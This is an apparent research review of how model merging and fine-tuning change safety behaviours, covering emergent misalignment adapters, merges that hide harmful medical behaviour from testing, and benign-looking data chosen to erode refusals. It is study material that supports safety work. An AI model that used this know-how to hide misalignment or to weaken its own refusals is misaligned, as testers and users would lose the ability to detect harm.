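In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested two safety behaviours in the same merge. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google. One copy, the grader, was trained on about 9,000 examples from CARES, a set of medical prompts with harm levels from 0 to 3. The other, the refuser, was trained on 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak, a set built to teach models to refuse harmful requests even when the wording disguises them. Both runs updated every weight and used the same learning rate and number of passes through the data. They then merged the two models in equal parts by four methods, including DARE-TIES, which drops some of the fine-tuning weight changes at random before applying TIES.

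| Model | Correct harm grades (%) | Attacks refused (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grader | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

Refusal survived every merge almost intact, while grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 12.9%.

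It is less clear that the merged models lost the ability to recognise harm. Guessing among four equally common grades would score 25%. The starting model scored 0.3%, so most of its answers probably contained no valid grade, and the same may be true of the merged models. A model that refuses a grading prompt gets no credit, however well it can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The grader refused fewer attacks than the starting model did, perhaps because it answered them with grades. If so, one fine-tune trains the model to refuse a prompt that the other trains it to grade, and the merged model can't do both in a single answer. Cao and colleagues found that models can still distinguish harmful requests after they stop refusing them, so a model's answers may not show what it can detect.

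### Is the larger update to blame?

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result to the difference in size between the two updates. The updates are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they do not oppose each other overall. But the refusal update has a norm of 0.84 to 1.41 in each layer, compared with 0.20 to 0.35 for the grading update. Where the two disagreed on the sign of a weight's change, the refusal update's sign prevailed in 73.5% of cases.

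This is a good explanation for TIES and DARE-TIES, which choose between entries by their size. It works less well for linear averaging, which halves both updates, so half of the grading update remains in the merge however large the refusal update is.

Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, give a formula that seems to favour the size explanation. If two updates are perpendicular and the shorter is δ times as long as the longer, the cosine between their sum and the shorter one is

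δ / √(1 + δ²)

When the refusal update is 4.5 times as long as the grading update, the merged update has a cosine of 0.22 with the grading update and 0.98 with the refusal update, so it points almost entirely in the refusal direction. In the linear approximation that Yoshida and colleagues use, the grading update still contributes half of its original effect, because the effects of the two updates add. The cosines therefore do not measure how much of each effect remains. On a given prompt, the refusal update can outweigh the grading update's contribution but cannot remove it.

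Choudhary and colleagues also retrained the refuser on only 9,000 examples, the same number as the grader. Grading still failed under three of the four methods, at 10.5% for linear averaging and SLERP and 0.4% for TIES. For linear averaging this was slightly worse than before, although the size explanation predicts an improvement. Under DARE-TIES, the results changed in the predicted direction, with grading rising to 20.0% and refusal falling to 29.2%. The researchers treat this as causal support for their explanation, but they acknowledge that the new refuser was also weaker on its own, refusing 77% of attacks instead of 88%. Training on datasets of equal size also does not guarantee updates with equal norms. The share of the refusal update's entries above 0.002 fell from 0.10% to 0.002%, which shows that the update shrank but not that it matched the grading update.

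Their search for the attention heads that each model needs is inconclusive. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, and this model has 104. After linear averaging, 43% of the heads that only the grader had needed were still necessary, compared with 82% of those that only the refuser had needed. After SLERP, the figures were 67% and 71%. The two methods produced nearly the same weights and scores here, so such a large difference in their results suggests that the head counts are unreliable.

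A norm-matched merge of the original models, which Choudhary and colleagues leave to future work, would test the size explanation more directly. It would scale the refusal update down to the norm of the grading update before averaging, and it would require no retraining. If the merged model still could not grade, the refusal update's larger norm could not be the reason. If it could grade, the norm would matter, but one would still have to check whether the scaled-down refusal update worked on its own. At less than a quarter of its original norm, it might no longer produce refusals, and grading would then return because the refusal behaviour it competed with was gone. An even simpler control would be to add half of the grading update and nothing else. If that model could not grade, halving alone would explain the loss.

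Experiments on image models give mixed evidence about norm matching. Yoshida and colleagues merged eight image classifiers, one of which they had trained at ten times the usual learning rate, making its update five to seven times longer. On the smaller of their two models, this lowered average accuracy from 70.4% to 63.6% with task arithmetic and from 74.0% to 59.1% with TIES. They then shrank the long update to the average norm of the others and briefly trained the shrunken model to reproduce the outputs it gave before shrinking. Accuracy recovered to 70.0% with task arithmetic and 73.1% with TIES, but some of the recovery may be due to the extra training rather than the rescaling.

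de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Task Alignment*, tried rescaling alone on models for tasks such as depth estimation and image segmentation. They shrank every update, layer by layer, to the norm of the shortest and then averaged. The merged model's overall score was 0.878, against 0.877 for plain averaging and 0.886 for task arithmetic with a tuned coefficient. Equal norms made almost no difference, although the researchers retrained the output stage for each task after merging, which could have repaired some of the damage from unequal norms.

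### When both models have the behaviour

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, built norm matching into their experiments from the start. They mixed two LoRA adapters according to

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ) ΔW_adapter + λ ΔW_other

Here ΔW_adapter is the adapter under study, and ΔW_other is a second adapter, rescaled to match the first one's norm in each part of the network. At λ = 0.4, the first adapter acts at 60% strength and the second at 40%. The second adapter could be random numbers or a benign adapter trained on an unrelated task.

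The adapters under study came from work on emergent misalignment. Their makers had trained them on bad medical advice or risky financial advice, for both Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each adapter produces a narrow behaviour, harmful answers in its own field, and a broad one, misaligned answers to general questions. Zhou and Rodolà report retention, the percentage of the original behaviour that remains after mixing. For the broad behaviour, retention depended almost entirely on the partner:

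| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, misaligned partner | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen, benign partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama, misaligned partner | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama, benign partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

Merging the medical adapter with the financial one, which is also misaligned, kept 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment at every mixing weight tested. Merging the medical adapter equally with a benign adapter removed nearly all of it. So the medical adapter at half weight causes almost no harm on general questions by itself, but adding the financial adapter at half weight produces nearly the full effect.

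One would expect this if the two updates push the model towards misalignment in a similar way. The merge weights them by 1 − λ and λ, which sum to 1, so whatever they have in common keeps its full strength at any value of λ. There is independent evidence of such a common part. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a direction from one misaligned model's activations and used it to reduce misalignment in models trained on other datasets. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured how far fine-tuning shifted a model's preference towards a fixed set of misaligned answers. The answers came from a medical fine-tune, but the financial and sports fine-tunes shifted towards them about as much (0.47 and 0.41) as the medical one did (0.45).

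Misalignment directions can differ between models fine-tuned on different data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared these directions in versions of OLMo-3.1-32B. The average cosine was 0.77 between the medical and financial versions, but −0.04 between the medical version and one trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made its misalignment worse. Merging the medical and insecure-code models might therefore remove much of the broad misalignment that both have, but nobody has tested this yet.

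### When only one model has it

When an adapter was merged with a benign partner, its broad behaviour usually faded faster than its narrow one. At λ = 0.4, Qwen's medical adapter kept 10% of its broad misalignment and 37% of its harmful medical answers. Zhou and Rodolà compared the two behaviours at seven mixing weights for each of the four adapters. Retention was significantly higher for the narrow behaviour in 22 of the 28 comparisons and for the broad behaviour in none.

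A random adapter had a similar effect, so the partner's skills are not the cause. At a mixing weight of λ = 0.25, the random adapter left 38% of the broad behaviour and 67% of the narrow one in Qwen's medical adapter, and 36% and 56% in Llama's. Qwen's financial adapter was an exception at this weight, keeping 87% and 88%. A mathematics adapter also reduced the broad behaviour more than the narrow one, even without norm matching. A retrieval adapter at its natural size removed both behaviours when it made up only a tenth of the mix, so a strongly aligned partner can do more than dilute them.

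How much of a behaviour survives also depends on the merging method. At λ = 0.1, linear averaging kept 85% of each behaviour in Qwen's medical adapter, while TIES kept 48% of the broad behaviour and 66% of the narrow one. DARE kept about as much as linear averaging, and DARE-TIES about as much as TIES.

### Could a dose threshold explain the difference?

Averaging multiplies the whole adapter by 1 − λ, yet the broad behaviour fades faster than the narrow one. Zhou and Rodolà conclude that the adapter stores the narrow behaviour more redundantly. A simpler possibility is that each behaviour appears only when the adapter's scale is above some threshold, and that the threshold is higher for the broad behaviour.

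Suppose that a harmless answer starts 10 logits ahead of a misaligned one. At full strength, the update adds 14 logits to the misaligned answer on medical questions and 12 on general questions. If these are the only two possible answers, the model gives the misaligned one 98% of the time on medical questions and 88% of the time on general ones. At three-quarters strength, the update adds 10.5 and 9 logits, and the rates fall to 62% and 27%. Retention is then 63% for the narrow behaviour and 31% for the broad one, even though the update's effect on the logits shrank by a quarter in both cases. These numbers are invented, but the random adapter had close to the same effect on Qwen's medical adapter at λ = 0.25.

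Turner and Soligo, in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, found direct evidence of such a threshold. An ordinary fine-tune on bad medical advice gave harmful answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones, so the broad behaviour was already weaker. They also trained models with a penalty on changing their answers outside medicine. Under a mild penalty, some models gave misaligned answers to general questions only after the researchers scaled up the weight update. Under a stronger penalty, scaling did not produce such answers. Those mildly penalised models had therefore learned the broad behaviour, but too weakly for it to show without scaling.

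How much of a fine-tuning update it takes to make a model misbehave on a prompt may depend on how far the prompt is from the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues measured this distance in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the training data tended to get less misaligned answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. If an update has less effect on distant prompts, less dilution in a merge should be enough for the model to answer them normally.

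Zhou and Rodolà's evidence for redundancy is also compatible with a threshold. They kept random subsets of an adapter's entries, with no second adapter involved, and the narrow behaviour again survived better than the broad one in all 30 comparisons. But unless one scales up the remaining entries, as DARE does, keeping a random 60% of an update also cuts its expected effect on each layer to 60%. On Qwen, this left about 30% of the narrow behaviour and at most about 10% of the broad one, much as diluting the adapter to 60% strength did. They report that scaling the adapter down, with no partner, produces the same pattern. This weakens their conclusion that the cause is a change of direction rather than size.

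An AI judge scored each answer for alignment, and answers below a cutoff counted as misaligned. Moving the cutoffs never reversed the ordering, so this scoring threshold did not create it. The model's own behaviour could still have a threshold. To test for one, researchers could track the log-probabilities of fixed narrow and broad answers as the dose falls. If both lost the same fraction of their original shift while the rates of misaligned answers diverged, a threshold would be enough to explain the difference.

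### How a merge can hide harm

A merged model can look safer than it is, because misalignment on general questions, the usual warning sign, can fade faster than the harmful behaviour itself. When Qwen's medical adapter is merged at λ = 0.4, the model keeps a tenth of its original misalignment on general questions but more than a third of its harmful medical behaviour.

Testers can check a merged model in the field of every fine-tune that went into it, but people who download models may not know what those fields are. They can also raise the merge coefficient and see whether misalignment appears, as it did when Turner and Soligo scaled up their updates. The coefficient may need to be large when the merge averages many models. Hitit and colleagues found that averages of public fine-tunes moved so little from the starting model that coefficients between 0.1 and 1.9 barely affected performance.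 Large coefficients can also break a model for unrelated reasons, so a bad answer from a scaled-up merge would justify further testing but wouldn't prove that the merge has a hidden behaviour.

### When neither parent has the full ability

Zhou and Rodolà's third case concerns activation oracles, adapters that let a model read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. One oracle had been trained to classify this activity, another to answer questions about system prompts, and a third, joint oracle to do both. The test was to discover a secret word that another model had been trained to conceal, a task none of the oracles had been trained on.

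On Qwen3-8B, the joint oracle found the secret word in 23.7% of tests, and neither single-task oracle exceeded 9.5%. Merges of the two single-task oracles scored between 6.2% and 12.6%. The best merge retained 53% of the joint oracle's ability to find secret words and 84% of its ability to classify, after correcting for chance.

To explain the shortfall, Zhou and Rodolà calculated how much of the joint update a merge could reproduce. Every weighted sum of two parent updates, αA + βB, lies in the plane that A and B define. The point in this plane closest to the joint update J is its projection, which comes from choosing α and β to minimise

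‖J − αA − βB‖²

The residual is the part of the joint update J that no choice of α and β can supply. Suppose that A = (1, 0, 0), B = (0, 1, 0) and J = (1, 1, 2). The closest merge is (1, 1, 0). Its squared norm is 2, compared with 6 for J, so by this measure it captures a third of the joint update. The merge cannot match the third entry because neither parent changed that weight.

For the real oracles, the best weighted sum of the parents' updates captured 37% of the joint update's squared norm on Qwen3-8B and 30% on Gemma-2-9B. Allowing different coefficients in each part of the network raised these figures only to 40% and 33%. The parents' updates were nearly perpendicular (cosines of 0.08 and 0.04), so they did not cancel each other out.

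With the residual alone, the model never found a secret word. Gradually adding the residual to the projection in Qwen3-8B raised accuracy almost linearly from 9.7% to 23.7%, so this ability shows no sign of the threshold that misalignment may have.

The projection proves that no weighted merge can reproduce this particular joint update, but a merge might still have the ability, since quite different weights can produce the same behaviour. The stronger evidence is that every merge Zhou and Rodolà tried fell well short, including TIES, which can leave the plane because it treats each weight separately. A useful control would be to train a second joint oracle with a different random seed and project it onto the first. If that projection also captured only about a third of the update, a low figure would be weak evidence that the ability was missing.

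## Do the size and direction of an update predict what it breaks?

The simplest guess is that a larger update causes more unintended change. Merging offers some support: update size distinguished the merges that collapsed from the harmless ones in Lee and colleagues' work, and a larger update can outweigh a smaller one. Fine-tuning without merging allows a cleaner test. One can train the same model many times with different settings and check whether it loses more of its earlier ability when its weights move farther.

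### What predicts forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, ran such a test to explain why models forget less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed example answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with both methods on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones, while supervised fine-tuning caused large losses in reaching the same level.

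Comparing explanations required hundreds of fully trained models, so they used a toy network with three layers. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothes and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so for a picture of a 4 the network could answer 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothes. For each possible predictor of this forgetting, they fitted a quadratic curve and reported R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

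| Possible predictor of forgetting | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL divergence on the new task | 0.93 |
| Strength of the update's strongest direction (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Norm weighted by each weight's importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Three measures of update size predicted forgetting far less well than KL did, though the list doesn't include the ordinary update norm. Some runs changed the weights a lot without causing forgetting, and others caused forgetting with a small change.

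Forward KL compares the answers of the starting model with those of the fine-tuned one:

KL = Σ π₀(y) · log [π₀(y) / π(y)]

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, π(y) is the probability after fine-tuning, and the sum runs over all answers. Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 20%. A fine-tune that keeps these probabilities has a KL of 0. One that puts 96% on the digit 0 and 1% on each of the others has a KL of 2.08, although its answers are just as correct. One of the supervised runs similarly concentrated its probability, because its training data labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Reinforcement learning rewarded any answer of the right parity, so the reward did not push the network away from its original probabilities among the correct digits.

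Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the link by choosing the training labels. They computed correct labels that stay as close as possible to the starting network's own answers. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is good evidence that forgetting depends on needless change in the outputs rather than on the training method itself.

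However, KL measures the change in a model's outputs rather than its weights. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how changing a model's answers about digits would damage its ability to recognise clothes. The fit was also looser for their language models, with an R² of 0.71.

### A weaker link in other models

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but it found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. Across 18 fine-tunes of two small Llama and Qwen models, using three training methods on three tasks, the correlation between KL and the average drop on other tasks was 0.52.

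The figures 0.96 and 0.52 are different statistics. The 0.52 is a correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, and its square, 0.27, is the share of variation that the line accounts for. The toy experiment also fitted a curve instead of a straight line, and its data came from hundreds of runs of one tiny network on one task. It is fairer to compare 0.27 with the 0.71 for language models. The gap is still considerable, but 0.27 is a rough figure because it comes from only 18 fine-tunes, with KL estimates from 100 examples each.

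In all six combinations of model and task, reinforcement learning had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting. But KL did not reliably predict which of the two supervised methods would forget more. One used answers from a larger Llama model and the other used the starting model's own correct answers, and the fine-tune with the higher KL forgot more in only two of the six combinations.

KL was also unreliable for comparing fine-tunes on different tasks. One Qwen fine-tune on general-knowledge questions had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14 points elsewhere, while another on arithmetic puzzles had a KL of 34.9 and lost less than one point. This may be partly because KL is summed over the tokens in an answer, so longer answers tend to have larger values. KL distinguishes gentle training methods from rough ones, but these results give little reason to rank individual fine-tunes by it.

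### Random updates of equal norm

To test whether size alone explains the damage, one replaces the update to each weight matrix with random noise of the same norm:

G · ‖ΔW‖ / ‖G‖

where ΔW is the real update and G is a matrix of random numbers with the same shape. Scaling each matrix separately also keeps the distribution of the change across the network.

Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the update that turns the Qwen3-0.6B base model into the assistant with two random updates of the same norm. The base model solved 59.5% of the GSM8K mathematics problems. With the real update, it solved 64.5%, although this test used the assistant's chat format instead of worked examples. With the random updates, it solved 4.1% and 4.8%.

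Another control kept the real update's singular values, which describe how its strength is spread across directions, but randomised the directions. That model solved 5.8%. An update's norm and singular values therefore don't determine whether it produces a working assistant or a broken model.

The real update did more damage than the noise on another measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. Perplexity on Wikipedia articles rose from 18.1 to 33.1 with the noise. It rose further, to 50.1, with the real update, because an assistant no longer predicts plain encyclopedia prose well. Which update changed the model more therefore depends on the test.

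The effect of size is clearer when the direction stays fixed. Altaf shrank the whole post-training update by about a quarter, and the assistant's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 62.3% to 65.8% under a different sampling procedure. Shrinking the update did not improve accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions.

### The safety basin

Larger models can tolerate a surprising amount of random change to their weights. In 2024, Peng and colleagues described a "safety basin", a region around an aligned model's weights. Random changes within this region leave the model's safety almost intact, but safety collapses beyond it. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended this to other abilities. They moved the weights of three models with seven or eight billion parameters along a random direction and tested general knowledge,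 mathematics, coding and safety at each distance. Scores stayed flat up to a certain distance and then fell steeply.

Chen, Wei and colleagues used a statistical test to establish with 99% confidence that, for Qwen2.5-7B, more than 90% of directions leave the safety score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01 per weight. The test addresses the worry that a few random directions may not be representative of a space with billions of dimensions.

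The remaining directions can be disastrous. When they searched for the worst direction of the same length, the models lost every tested ability at the smallest step they tried. Fine-tuning directions fell in between:

- The direction towards an official later version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved much like a random one.
- The direction of a fine-tune on Alpaca had a narrower basin with steeper sides.
- Ten training steps on harmful answers gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while general knowledge, mathematics and coding survived.

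Because they rescaled every direction to the same norm, only direction can explain these differences.

A rough calculation shows how much an update's direction can matter. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 7% to 64%. Training took 25 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005. Adam, the standard optimiser, usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. If they used it, no weight changed by much more than 0.00125, and the update's norm was at most about an eighth of the norm of the noise that leaves safety unchanged in most directions. The two papers used different harmful requests, but that could hardly account for such a contrast.

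The basin's width depends on the model and the ability. Larger models have wider basins. Chen, Wei and colleagues saw only a smooth slope in a model with half a billion parameters, which may be why noise was so destructive in Altaf's small Qwen model. They also found that safety had a much narrower basin than general ability in their Mistral model.

Abilities also fail at different rates as training continues. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Alpaca, its compliance with harmful requests rose from 6% to 75% after 100 examples, then changed little, reaching 71% after 5,000. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, kept falling, from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000.

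The basin's floor is flat partly because these benchmarks mark each answer as right or wrong, so a model's probabilities can drift for some time before any mark changes. On benchmarks that score the probabilities directly, Chen, Wei and colleagues found a smooth curve and no basin. They argue that the scoring threshold doesn't fully explain the basin, because inside it the model often words its answers differently and still gets them right. A model can therefore change without its score changing, and one near the edge of its basin would pass the same tests as one at the centre.

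### Counting weights and directions

Shenfeld and colleagues found that rounding explains why reinforcement learning had appeared to leave most weights unchanged in earlier research. That sparsity would have explained why reinforcement learning forgets so little, if the number of weights an update changes matters more than the update's length. Many training runs store weights in bfloat16, a number format with only eight significant bits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 0.02 gives 0.02 again. When the researchers repeated the training with a more precise format, the models performed identically, but the updates were no longer sparse.

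Altaf ran into the same problem in a first round of fine-tunes with bfloat16 weights, where between 77% and 98% of the weights never changed. A count of unchanged weights may therefore reflect the number format more than the training.

Any matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with its own strength, called a singular value. The rank of an update is the number of directions with nonzero strength, rather than the number of weights changed. A low rank would suggest a small, targeted change. Full fine-tuning technically produces updates of full rank, so researchers use softer measures, which can give completely different results for the same matrix.

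Suppose an update has ten directions, one with strength 10 and nine with strength 1. One common approach counts every direction with at least 1% of the largest strength, which gives all ten. Stable rank instead divides the sum of the squared strengths by the largest square:

stable rank = (100 + 9) / 100 = 1.09

The update has one strong direction and a long tail of weak ones, so the count includes every available direction even though the stable rank is close to one.

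Real updates show the same pattern. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on instructions and expressed each measure as a share of its maximum. The count was 97.3% for the update and 99.6% for random noise, so by that measure the two looked almost the same. Stable rank was 9.7% for the update and 43.6% for the noise, a more than fourfold difference.

Stable rank is better at detecting structure, but it does not show what the structure is for. In this model, training on instructions, Wikipedia articles and code produced updates with nearly the same stable rank. The most concentrated update came from training on Wikipedia text with its words in random order, which a model can learn little from.

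The rank of the whole weight matrix is even less informative. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that post-training barely changes it and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial. But in Altaf's test, the noise that ruined Qwen3-0.6B's mathematics changed this rank by only 0.5%, and the real update changed it by 0.13%.

### Curvature: which directions matter

None of these measures takes account of how strongly a model's answers depend on each direction. Curvature does. When the weights do not change, the KL between the old and new models is zero, its lowest possible value. Around a lowest point a smooth function is nearly flat at first and then rises with the square of the distance. For a small update Δ,

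KL ≈ ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, contains the curvature in every direction. To compute it, one lets the model answer a set of prompts and finds how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the log-probability of each answer. Multiplying these sensitivities in pairs and averaging over the answers gives F.

Suppose a model has two weights that don't interact, with a curvature of 100 for the first and 1 for the second. Changing the first weight by 0.1 gives a KL of ½ · 100 · 0.1² = 0.5, while the same change to the second gives 0.005. The two updates have equal norms, but the first changes the model's answers a hundred times as much, measured by KL.

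For a random update of norm η in a model with n weights, the expected KL is

η² · (total curvature) / 2n

In the example, this is 0.01 · 101 / 4, or about 0.25, the average of the two cases. In a model with billions of weights and only a few steep directions, almost all of a random update's length falls in flat directions. This would explain why most random directions are harmless at moderate distances. Fine-tuning follows the gradient of its training data and can move the weights directly along a steep direction.

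The formula may also explain why KL predicted forgetting better than the norm did, since KL already includes the curvature. But the importance-weighted norm in the toy experiment also included curvature, through the Fisher matrix for the old task, and its R² was only 0.58. The approximation holds only for small updates, and some of those runs may have changed the weights too much.

### An overlap score for safety

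Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, used curvature to predict which fine-tunes damage safety. They computed the Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, after compressing each module's weights to 4,096 numbers by random projection because the full matrix would be far too large. They compressed the fine-tuning update ΔW in the same way, which gives a shorter vector z, and calculated

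overlap score = zᵀ F z

Apart from the factor of ½, this is the formula for KL on safe answers. A high score means the update moves far along directions those answers depend on.

Researchers fine-tuned two assistant models on seven datasets. An AI judge then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful).

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
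|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries (SamSum) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random GSM8K problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 selected Alpaca examples | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
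| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

With full fine-tuning, the overlap score was high for the openly harmful data and the bad medical advice, and clearly lower for the first three datasets. That is a success for a measure that doesn't require testing the model's answers. But bad medical advice is harmful by most standards, even though Springer and colleagues call it "seemingly benign". Finding harmless data that damages safety is a harder problem.

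The selected Alpaca examples are such a case. Springer and colleagues chose them because their gradients resemble those of harmful data, and training on them made Llama nearly as harmful as training on bad advice did. The overlap score did not clearly separate them from the benign datasets. The score would also have missed much of the damage from training Qwen on GSM8K, where the overlap was low but harmfulness rose from 1.24 to 3.42.

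For LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. LoRA can add new dominant directions to a matrix, and Springer and colleagues suggest that these make curvature measurements from before fine-tuning less reliable.

The score also mixes an update's direction with its size. Doubling an update without changing its direction quadruples the score, so a harmful dataset could score high only because its update is larger. Dividing the score by the squared norm of the compressed update would isolate direction. Comparing the score's predictions with predictions from the norm alone would show how much the curvature adds. Without that comparison, the score's success with full fine-tuning could be due to either the direction or the size of the updates.

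### Steep directions can come later

In Springer and colleagues' theory, an update can become harmful even if the first gradient is perpendicular to every direction on which safety depends. The gradient changes as the weights move, which can bend the path towards a steep direction. The distance travelled in that direction then grows with the square of training time, and the harm grows with the square of that distance. The harm therefore grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training would multiply it by 16.

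This would explain why safety can seem stable and then fail abruptly. The result applies only early in training, and only if the path bends towards a steep direction. Measuring that bend in a large model took too much compute, so the experiments do not test the fourth-power law itself.

Guo and colleagues have evidence that the first direction does not determine the outcome by itself. They used two methods to rank Alpaca examples by how strongly their gradients conflict with safety, then fine-tuned three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the 100 examples with the least conflict. The models then complied with 53% to 71% of harmful requests, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. Choosing low-conflict examples reduced compliance in most cases but did not preserve refusal.

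Guo and colleagues also measured curvature before and after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. In part of the last layer, the curvature for refusals rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. They conclude that fine-tuning sharpens the path from recognising harm to refusing, which makes refusal fragile.

The sharpening may instead result from lost refusals. The method measures gradients for a fixed refusal, which shrink as the model becomes more certain of it. For a single token with probability p, the gradient for that token's logit is 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 99% and 0.5 when p is 50%. Curvature depends on the square of the gradient, so it is 2,500 times higher at 50%. A model that has become less inclined to refuse will therefore show higher curvature for refusals, whatever the cause. The same effect could explain why safety training lowered this curvature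 about a hundredfold in most layers.

### Do safety directions exist?

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* that a developer cannot cleanly preserve safety by removing the part of every fine-tuning update that lies along the few directions that safety might depend on. They studied five Llama and Qwen models. Their candidate safety directions were those along which post-training, or a separate round of safety training, had changed the weights most, and a set of such directions is called a subspace.

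They fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update inside the candidate subspace or, as a control, inside a random subspace of the same dimension. Both subspaces contained about the same share of the update's squared norm, and this share was no higher for harmful updates than for mathematical ones. But keeping the candidate part preserved more of the mathematical skill after mathematical training, and more of the harm after harmful training, than keeping the random part. The candidate directions seem to have a strong effect on behaviour in general, not just on safety.

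Similarly, after training on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, removing the candidate directions reduced harmfulness and mathematical skill together. Harmful updates also overlapped with the alignment update no more than useful ones did.

One possible exception in their results is Qwen2.5-7B trained on the mixture. Keeping the quarter of directions that alignment had changed most raised its harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.56, while keeping a random quarter raised it to about 1.4. Its accuracy in mathematics was 75% in every case. The difference in harmfulness is small and comes from one model, but a partly separate safety subspace would produce such a difference.

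Springer and colleagues and Ponkshe and colleagues define their subspaces differently, which may explain why their findings appear to conflict. Springer and colleagues look for directions in which a small change to the weights would alter safe answers most, while Ponkshe and colleagues look for directions in which training changed the weights most. In the two-weight example, training might move the flat second weight by 0.5 and the steep first weight by 0.1. The second weight accounts for most of the movement, but the KL from the first is four times as large (0.5 against 0.125).

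Springer and colleagues argue that safety is sensitive to a few directions, but they do not show that other abilities are insensitive to them. Ponkshe and colleagues argue that the powerful directions contribute to both safety and other abilities. Both claims can be true, and together they would explain why removing steep directions from an update also removes some of the new skill. The evidence so far conflicts only with the stronger claim that a few directions affect only safety, and Ponkshe and colleagues tested just two ways of finding such directions.

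A direct test would compute two Fisher matrices for the same model, one from safe answers and one from mathematical ones. It would then find the directions in which changing the weights strongly affects the safe answers but barely affects the mathematical ones, and remove only those directions from an update. If the model still refused harmful requests and kept its mathematical skill, it would have a usable safety subspace after all.

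### What a norm can show by itself

A norm can place a limit on harm, provided one also knows the steepest curvature λ. For small updates, the KL cannot exceed

½ λ ‖Δ‖²

In the two-weight example, λ is 100, so an update of norm 0.1 cannot produce a KL above 0.5. Without knowing λ, we cannot use the norm to limit the KL. In real models, the KL would also be far below the limit for updates in most directions, as the contrast between random and worst-case directions shows.

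Norms are more useful for comparing updates that share a direction, or for ruling out size as the cause of a difference. For example, Cao and colleagues' Llama model kept refusing after training on GSM8K but not after training on Alpaca. If the GSM8K update is at least as large as the Alpaca update, size cannot explain why the model stopped refusing after Alpaca. If it is smaller, one can scale it up to the same norm and repeat the test. If the model still refuses and still solves mathematics problems, the difference must lie in the direction of the updates. If it stops refusing but otherwise works normally, it had kept refusing after GSM8K because that update was smaller.

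## Does further training return a model to its pre-training behaviour?

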